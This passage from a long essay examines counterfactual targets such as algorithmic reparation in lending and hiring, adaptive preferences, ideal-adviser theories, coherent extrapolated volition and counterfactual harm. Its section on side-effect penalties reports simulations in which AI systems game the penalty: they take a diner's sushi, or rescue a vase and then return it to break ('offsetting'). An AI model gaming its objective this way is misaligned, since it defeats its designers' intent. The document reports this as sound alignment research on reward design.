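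Later research has looked at longer periods. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies systems with limited places, such as colleges, in which one generation's success affects the next. Gaps can appear even if the groups start out equal and selection is fair and based on merit. Chance and social network effects can also reopen gaps that have closed. A society that reached the corrected world's distribution might therefore drift away from it. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, find that a short-term fairness rule can greatly reduce utility even when two groups are nearly identical, whereas simple investment policies can remove long-term gaps with little loss.

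Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer policy would be better for lenders as well as borrowers. They simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit scores from 300 to 850. In one version, repaying a loan raised a score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being refused lowered it by 50. A default cost the lender five times what it earned from a repaid loan, so the lender broke even at a repayment probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent. But a loan raised the borrower's score on average whenever that probability exceeded 150/225, or 67 per cent. At probabilities between the two, the lender would lose money on average while the borrower's score would tend to rise, and some borrowers would come back as better customers.

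The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was at first about 655. When the researchers tested each policy on returning applicants, they found that for every cut-off from there down to about 580, a more generous policy was better for either the lender or the worse-off group and at least as good for the other. This comparison leaves out the lender's losses in the first round.

The result also depended on the fairness rule, which in that simulation was meant to reduce the refusal rate of the worse-off group. A rule meant to equalise refusal rates also raised the cut-off for white applicants, from around 600 to as much as 700. Under that rule, the lender did best on returning applicants when it gave fairness no weight.

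Valdrighi and colleagues found a more worrying effect in an extreme version where repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150. More generous lending made Black applicants less likely to repay in future, yet the lender's accuracy improved because more of the people it refused next time really would have defaulted. A developer who checked only accuracy would mistake this harm for an improvement.

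These models rely on assumed rules for how scores change, so they can't predict what a particular bank's policy would do. But they show that lending to people as if the injustice had never happened may not bring them closer to the position they would have been in without it.

### Starting from present injustice

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, build on Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism but want developers to replace fairness with repair. They use the term "algorithmic idealism" for methods that assume a meritocratic society and try to cancel out differences between groups. They propose instead giving resources according to need, taking into account how disadvantages tied to race, sex and disability combine. Davis and Williams (2026) make this case in a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

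The hiring example in *Algorithmic Reparation* is a recruitment tool that Amazon began to develop in 2014. Amazon trained it on ten years of its own employment data, which came from a mostly male workforce. The company left sex out of the data, but the tool relied on substitutes, such as a degree from a women's college, and gave women lower scores. Amazon eventually abandoned it. *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests that a reparative tool would use gender openly and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. In criminal justice, a reparative tool would require a higher risk score to classify a Black defendant as likely to reoffend. *Algorithmic Reparation* also opposes using any system that can't serve such ends.

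A higher score in hiring can get a capable applicant a job that she would do well. But a higher credit score would not solve the borrower's problem, because the ordinary loan would still be worth −0.5 to her even if the bank raised her score enough for her to qualify.

Lohia and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Fairness*, avoid this by leaving the lending model as it is and changing the applicant's finances. They trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2020 to predict who would get a loan at a favourable rate. For each Black applicant the model rejected, they calculated how much help with the deposit or existing debts would reverse the decision. For example, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home might qualify with a $5,000 grant, which would reduce the loan to 80 per cent of the price.

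For conventional mortgages, the model refused 41,830 Black applicants. Help of this kind could reverse 39,028 of those refusals, at a total cost of $891 million for deposits plus $3.6 million a month towards debts. Using the same method, So and colleagues assessed a reparations programme in Evanston, Illinois, which offers $25,000 for housing. In the surrounding county, putting that sum towards a deposit would reverse only 500 of 1,843 refusals.

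Such a grant reduces what the applicant has to borrow, as the subsidised deposit did in the loan example. But So and colleagues calculated the amount that would change the lender's decision, which may be less than a borrower needs to keep up the payments. They acknowledge that critics might fear another wave of foreclosures. They also had no credit scores and counted only people who had applied.

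The law may restrict who can run programmes of this kind. American lenders can set up special purpose credit programmes, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes as a way to extend credit to economically disadvantaged groups. So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, modelled race-neutral and race-conscious programmes and found that the race-conscious ones would do more to reduce the racial gap in housing wealth. But the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that a federal rule, effective July 21, 2026, prohibits for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programmes.

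The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò (2022) argues in *The Constructive View of Reparations and Philosophical Frameworks of Global Justice* that reparations for slavery and colonialism should consist in building a just world, and that the places that inherited the liabilities of the past should pay the most towards it. This involves money and land, but also changing the institutions that keep producing unequal results. A grant would help the borrower with one loan, while a reform might make buying a home depend less on what her parents owned.

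Táíwò holds that a just world would give everyone the capabilities they need to relate to one another as equals, according to a review of his book in *Mind* (*Reconsidering Reparations, by Olúfẹḿi O. Táíwò*). He compares the system that slavery and colonialism created to a network of water channels, which still carries advantages to some places and disadvantages to others. He does not measure harm against a world without slavery and colonialism, partly because of the non-identity problem. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, distinguishes this ambition to remake society from redress for particular wrongs, and notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means.

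### What repair still needs to know

These proposals still need some account of what injustice did, even though none of them requires a bank to treat its customers as if they lived in another world. So and colleagues say that a reparative approach should start by analysing "what the counterfactual distribution would look like" without historical bias. They therefore compared neighbourhoods that a federal agency had given its worst grade in the late 1930s with better-graded neighbourhoods nearby. In the 1940s, the expected return from buying a home and keeping it for ten years was 16 to 20 percentage points lower in the worst-graded areas. Unrecorded differences between the neighbourhoods could explain some of that gap.

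The proposal to raise women's scores in hiring also needs an estimate of how much discrimination has lowered them. Without one, a developer can't tell whether to add 2 points or 20. Some resources could be distributed by need alone, but that would not distinguish disadvantages caused by injustice from other disadvantages.

The question arises for Táíwò's view when the costs have to be divided. The reviewer in *Mind* asks how far rich countries such as Singapore, Ireland, Qatar and Finland owe their wealth to slavery and colonialism. Present wealth is an imperfect guide, because later wrongs, resistance movements and luck with natural resources have also affected it. Tracing every advantage through history would be hopelessly complex. The reviewer suggests that identifying debts between particular states may be more practical, such as any reparations that France owed Haiti in 1804 and never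 paid.

Still, these accounts can be much less detailed than a complete corrected world. Suppose two borrowers each have a 30 per cent risk of default, one because an unjust law impoverished her family and the other because he gambled away his savings. An accurate forecast would treat them alike, and so might a programme based only on need. A reparative programme would favour the first borrower, so its administrators would need evidence that the law made her family poorer. They would need to estimate whether her risk would otherwise have been 10 or 15 per cent only if the size of her grant depended on it. Evanston's programme does not require such an estimate because it offers the same $25,000 to Black residents who lived in the city between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did.

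## What follows for other targets defined by a counterfactual?

An AI system could also have a target defined by a different counterfactual, such as doing what people would want if they were better informed, or leaving the world much as it would be if the system had done nothing. These targets must meet the same four requirements: a definite change, a definite result, a reason to accept that result as a standard, and guidance for action in the actual world.

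### Preferences formed under injustice

A system that learns people's preferences accurately can still prolong an injustice. Suppose hospitals have long turned away most women who apply to train as surgeons, and many women students have stopped considering surgery. A careers assistant that learns what students like will suggest surgery mostly to men. Fewer women will then hear about training posts, and the next group of women students will have even less reason to consider surgery.

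*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the dominant approach to alignment "preferentist" because that approach treats preferences as an adequate account of people's values and tries to satisfy them. One of the paper's objections is that expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, does not determine which preferences are morally acceptable.

Preferences that people form by adjusting to bad conditions are called *adaptive preferences*. The philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the term, had in mind the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster thought such preferences irrational because people form them unconsciously, according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader.

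Elster's account suggests correcting the student's preference by asking what she would prefer if hospitals admitted women on equal terms. Equal admission is a much smaller counterfactual change than removing sexism from history. It concerns one option and a person who already exists, and hospitals can partly test the answer by opening the posts to women and asking her again.

Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that people might give up after examining them and experiencing better conditions. The student's preference for nursing would probably not count on this definition, since nurses can flourish, but it might on Elster's. Designers therefore need to decide what makes a preference defective before they can say which preferences a system should correct.

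Khader also warns against mistaking a choice between bad options for a preference. In one of her examples, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused. Her choice shows how she ranks the options she has, but not how she would rank better ones. Yet a health assistant could endanger her by advising her to do what she would do in a safer marriage, much as the ordinary loan hurt a borrower who had less money than in the corrected world.

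### Is it paternalistic to correct them?

If an assistant overrides what a woman says she wants because she would supposedly want something else in a just society, it treats her as unable to judge her own life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum responds to this charge in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) by making *capability* the political goal, rather than actual functioning. A capability is a real opportunity that a person may decline. The careers assistant would make sure that the student could train as a surgeon, without pushing her to do so. Nussbaum says this only partly avoids the problem, because her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning that many people don't use in their lives.

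Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, likewise places requirements on the options a person has rather than on the one she ends up preferring. Two students might both choose nursing when only one could have trained as a surgeon. The other then has a complaint about her options, even if nursing suits her perfectly.

Khader wants public institutions to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this lets her answer the charge of paternalism fairly easily when people want to flourish, but she accepts that some people don't, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory.

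These replies make corrected preferences easier to defend than corrected savings. The assistant can tell the student about surgery, help her visit an operating theatre and accept her answer. It doesn't need to estimate what she would have wanted if she had grown up in a society that had never discriminated against women. If designers aimed at that preference, they would face all the difficulties of a history change and would also have to explain why a wish she has never had should count for more than the one she has.

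### The conditional fallacy

Another proposal is to ask what people would want if they were fully informed. The simplest version has a well-known flaw, because imagining people fully informed can remove the needs it was supposed to identify. Someone who plans to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know, and so would have no desire to look.

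This is an example of the *conditional fallacy*, which the philosopher Robert Shope made famous in 1978. The fallacy is to define a thing by what would be true if something were different, when that difference would change the thing itself.

A target defined by the absence of past injustice can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a system aims to satisfy the preferences Ana would have had if the government had never seized her family's land. She would probably not have been born in that world, but even if she had been, she would not want compensation, because nobody would owe her any. The system would therefore give no weight to her actual claim.

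The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version in 1986 that tries to avoid the fallacy. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take an actual person, A, with all of A's ignorance and confusion.
2. Imagine A+, who is A with complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and with no faults in reasoning about how to achieve goals.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation.

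In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need the fluids himself, but that doesn't affect his advice. Theories of this kind are called *ideal-adviser theories*.

Designers could make the same repair for a corrected world by asking what that world's Ana would want the actual Ana to seek if she knew everything that had happened to the actual Ana's family. She might well tell the actual Ana to claim compensation. Her advice would be a better guide than her own preferences, but most of it would come from her knowledge of the actual world.

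The repair may be incomplete. Railton accepts that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires, and that giving someone so much information may change the interests we want to measure. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* discusses the similar concern that reasons people have because they are not ideal could be "lost or altered" when a theory idealises them.

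Railton also asks whether there is a definite answer to what A+ would want. He starts with small changes in belief. We can be fairly confident that if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such changes might lead to A+, provided that the order in which Lonnie learned things made no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

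### When idealised selves disagree

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel gives reasons to doubt that one adviser could have all the relevant knowledge. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections and applied them to proposals for AI.

One problem is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the same person will have many ideal advisers, who may disagree. Sobel argues that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make someone unable to experience another without bias. Suppose Maria could become a nun or a touring musician. An adviser who had spent 30 years in a convent would not experience touring as a lifelong musician does.

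The adviser might live one life, forget it, live the other, and then recover both sets of memories. But remembering the convent as someone who has also toured the world is different from having lived there and known nothing else. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad.

Having each version of Maria rate the options numerically would not remove the disagreement. Suppose the version who became a nun rates the convent 8 and touring 3, and the version who became a musician rates them 4 and 9. Both options then average 6. If the musician had used numbers twice as large, the convent would average 8 and touring 10.5. If she had used numbers half as large, the convent would average 5 and touring 3.75. Each version's ranking is the same in all three cases, and nothing in either life determines how to compare their scales.

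Sobel's remaining objection is that an adviser used to a perfect existence might consider the actual person better off dead. People sometimes feel this way about life after a severe brain injury, although someone living that life may value it.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a model based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which many simulated versions of a person form a parliament, vote and make trades. This produces an answer without requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. But the result may depend on which versions get seats, and none of them would have the experience to compare every life. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, as the post is called, asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept it as the final answer to conflicts between different people.

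The better defence is that a designer may not need imagined advisers to be right in every case. An ideal-adviser theory that defines a person's good does need this, but a system that uses the advisers only as evidence can tolerate some errors and disagreements.

### Why an informed preference might have authority

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who base value on desires have no good reason to idealise those desires. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, Enoch thinks improving someone's desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track something that is good independently of them.

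Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might make sure that the person is equally hungry each time and clears their palate between flavours, so that they respond to the ice cream rather than to the toothpaste they used beforehand. The tester can do this without believing in a correct favourite that is independent of the person's tastes.

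This reply supports a target defined by an ideal adviser more than one defined by a corrected world. Learning about surgery gives the student a better idea of what she is accepting or rejecting. She would have wanted to be a surgeon if history had gone differently, but that alone doesn't show that she has misunderstood anything. She might have wanted it in that world because her friends were doing it.

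### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a target of this kind for an AI far more powerful than people. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes where they agree.

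A man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his wishes better than doing what he said. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because Fred would reject it if he were more like the person he wants to be.

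CEV could remove the effects of prejudice in the same way, without relying on a different past. Someone who dislikes lending to members of group 1 might drop the attitude after learning more about them and reflecting on it. But if some people would still endorse their prejudice after this reflection, CEV would include it among their wishes, though other people's wishes might oppose or outweigh it. That prejudice might never have existed in a world without the original injustice.

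"Grown up farther together" starts from people who exist now, though it may sound like an alternative history. Yudkowsky includes it because people develop through contact with others, so predicting how each would develop alone in a padded cell would be misleading. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise defines the target by what currently existing humans would want. The target therefore includes Ana, with her family's history and her claim to compensation.

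### What CEV does about uncertainty

Predicting how billions of people would mature together means predicting choices that nobody has made, as does predicting what a family would have done with its land. Yudkowsky describes the difficulties using three rough measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. *Muddle* is how much those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now.

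When spread is large, CEV is supposed to leave options open for people to decide later. If the wishes are too chaotic, an early version of the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely. Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so a strong, clear objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference from 60 per cent.

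This is a more careful response to uncertainty than entering an expected value of 50 for every family, but it works only when waiting is acceptable. A bank that leaves an application open for years has in effect refused the loan, and some harms get worse while a system waits.

Extrapolating further may also reduce agreement. A commenter in a discussion of *CEV* argued that people differ widely in who they wish to be, so it might be better to find the wishes they share first and then extrapolate those. Extrapolating before looking for shared wishes could give a different result, so the order is another choice for the designer.

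Yudkowsky replied to Sobel's objections in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He doubts that living a life always puts someone in a better position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he would not want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He also thinks an idealised adviser should judge people's lives by outcomes, rather than by how far they fall short of its own perfect existence, so it need not conclude that they would be better off dead. But he admits he has no good idea how such an adviser could value conscious experiences without having any.

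CEV gives little guidance for systems that exist today. Arbital reserves it for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. Yudkowsky thinks that, in everyday life, someone helping another person should not go beyond what that person would readily agree to, and should accept their disagreement if they have heard the argument and still disagree.

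### Agreement instead of idealised preferences

Other proposals rely more on agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning each system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards. A lending assistant, for example, might have to explain every refusal and warn borrowers about loans they are unlikely to repay. Neither rule depends on what an applicant would have saved in a counterfactual world.

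*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes methods for combining people's different values, including contractualist ones, which look for principles that people could agree to, and constitutional ones, which give a system written principles. It cites work showing that no single objective can satisfy everyone. It also covers research on how people and AI systems change each other, which suggests that a standard people agree on today may need revising. A forum post, *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions*, treats CEV as an earlier attempt with limitations and calls for work on a constitution for superintelligent AI.

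Actual agreement has a clear advantage over predicted agreement because people can check who took part and what they accepted. But the participants negotiate from positions shaped by history. If members of group 1 have less money and fewer lawyers, they may accept lending rules that they would reject if they could afford to wait.

Designers could respond by asking what everyone would accept if they bargained as equals. This brings back a counterfactual and so risks the conditional fallacy. People who had always been equals might see no need for rules that protect the poorer party. Southwood discusses this difficulty for contractualism, which needs strict conditions on the imagined agreement but also has to reflect how people actually are. He considers having the imagined parties advise us about our situation, as A+ advises A, but notes that this also faces formidable challenges. A more modest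 remedy is to make the real negotiation fairer, for example by paying for group 1's lawyers.

### Which baseline should a system leave undisturbed?

Some counterfactual targets have much narrower aims. A robot that carries a box across a room should not knock over a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study penalties for such side effects. At each step, the system receives

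reward for the task − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the actual state departs from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. One of their measures is the average loss in how easily the system can reach other possible states. Breaking 100 vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it brings a larger penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. In another, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the system earns a reward for taking the vase off.

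| Baseline | What the actual state is compared with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system started | System often takes the sushi away | Vase stays safe |
| Inaction | The world if the system had never acted | Diner eats | System often puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the system had not taken its last action | Diner eats | Vase stays safe |

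A system with the starting state as its baseline has an incentive to stop the diner from eating, because nobody can restore eaten sushi. This happened with two of the three measures of deviation. In an unjust society, such a system could similarly have an incentive to block reforms that are hard to reverse.

The inaction baseline avoids this but can make it worthwhile for the system to rescue the vase and then let it break. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the system earns 50 for the rescue and then loses 1 for every step the vase stays intact. With 15 steps left, leaving the vase alone gives 50 − 15 = 35, while putting it back so that it breaks after 2 steps gives 50 − 2 = 48. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and it occurred in five of the eight versions of the penalty they tested with this baseline.

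The stepwise baseline penalises each change only once, when the system makes it, so the system gains nothing by undoing the rescue later. To catch delayed effects, the method also predicts what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. If the system puts a vase on the belt, for example, the prediction includes the vase breaking two steps later.

This baseline is definite and covers a very short time, which makes it much easier to calculate than a world without an old injustice. But it can't support repair, because a vase the system broke yesterday is already broken in today's baseline, and the penalty gives the system no reason to replace it. The same rule applied to property would treat every past seizure as settled.

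Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Measured against that baseline, the system would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Staying on the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to choose it, and a similar baseline is hard to define for every task.

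### Harm compared with what?

Avoiding harm is a similar target, because the usual account of harm also rests on a counterfactual comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity that a system can minimise. They compare the person's actual outcome with what they would have had if the system had taken some *default action*:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

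They then subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where a larger λ makes the system more reluctant to cause harm.

Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have the same survival rate, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. Its expected harm compared with no treatment is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while treatment 1 causes none. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

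Richens and colleagues prove that an objective based only on actions and actual outcomes can't reliably make this distinction when conditions change. In a model of antipsychotic doses, they found that a slightly lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the benefit. So a counterfactual can be useful, even necessary, when the causal model is good and the comparison is clear.

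The choice of default can change whether an act counts as harm. In another of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Let Bob's utility be 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. If the default is that Alice gives him nothing, the harm is 0 − 0 = 0. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. Alice's action and Bob's outcome are the same in both cases. The default differs because Alice owes Bob the clubs only in the second, so we can't use the calculation to find out what she owes him.

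The coffee worker's case has the same structure, since the company's wage left the worker better off than no contact would have, but worse off than fair contact. Richens and colleagues say that practitioners must choose the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, but someone has to choose that level too.

Designers must also decide which consequences to count. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, who has $2, and this stops Eve from stealing both dollars. Overall, Bob is $1 better off than if Alice had left him alone. If Eve's behaviour is held fixed, so that she steals nothing, Alice has cost him $1. Richens and colleagues prefer to hold Eve's behaviour fixed here, but they prefer to count the overall effect when Alice painlessly kills a captive whom Eve is about to torture to death, although the same causal model describes both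 cases.

A narrow task can make the baseline less controversial. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help experts choose among possible answers. Harm occurs when an expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the system's help. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method looks for settings that stay below it. With a limit of 2 per cent, a system for reading scans could turn at most 20 correct diagnoses per 1,000 scans into errors on average. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system has an obvious reason to use unaided doctors as the baseline, and it can measure that baseline by having doctors read some scans without help.

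### Difficulties that come from undoing history

All of these targets require someone to choose what changes and what stays fixed, and most involve some choices that nobody actually made. A corrected world also usually covers a much longer period, which creates difficulties the others mostly avoid.

| Target | What is different | Period it covers | Do the same people exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World without past injustice | An old law or practice never existed | Often a century or more | Often not |
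| Corrected adaptive preference | An option was open to someone | Part of one life | Yes |
| Ideal adviser | A person is fully informed | The person's possible lives | Yes |
| CEV | Living people learn and mature together | Possibly long, starting now | Yes, at the start |
| Stepwise side-effect penalty | A system skipped its last action | One action and its later effects | Usually |
| Counterfactual harm | A system took a default action | From the action to its outcome | Usually |

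Errors in predicting people's choices have less time to accumulate over one treatment than over five generations. A patient who takes a drug today would still exist if the doctor had prescribed something else, but most people alive today would not exist if a major injustice in 1900 had never happened. The injustice may also have helped create the groups whose positions a modeller wants to compare. Lonnie's ideal adviser only has to be an informed version of him, so nobody has to work out whether his nationality would exist in another history.

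The other targets can run into these difficulties too if designers extend them far enough. Suppose an AI system runs for a century under a penalty that compares the world with one in which it was never switched on. By then, its actions will have affected when many couples met and had children, so the two worlds would contain largely different people, even if the system had never done anything unjust. Returning to that baseline could also mean taking away medicines or housing that living people depend on, much as restoring the original use of the waterhole would have endangered the invaders' children.

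A counterfactual doesn't gain moral authority by covering a shorter period. Alice's decision about the golf clubs takes a moment, and everyone involved would exist either way, but designers still have to know whether Bob has paid.
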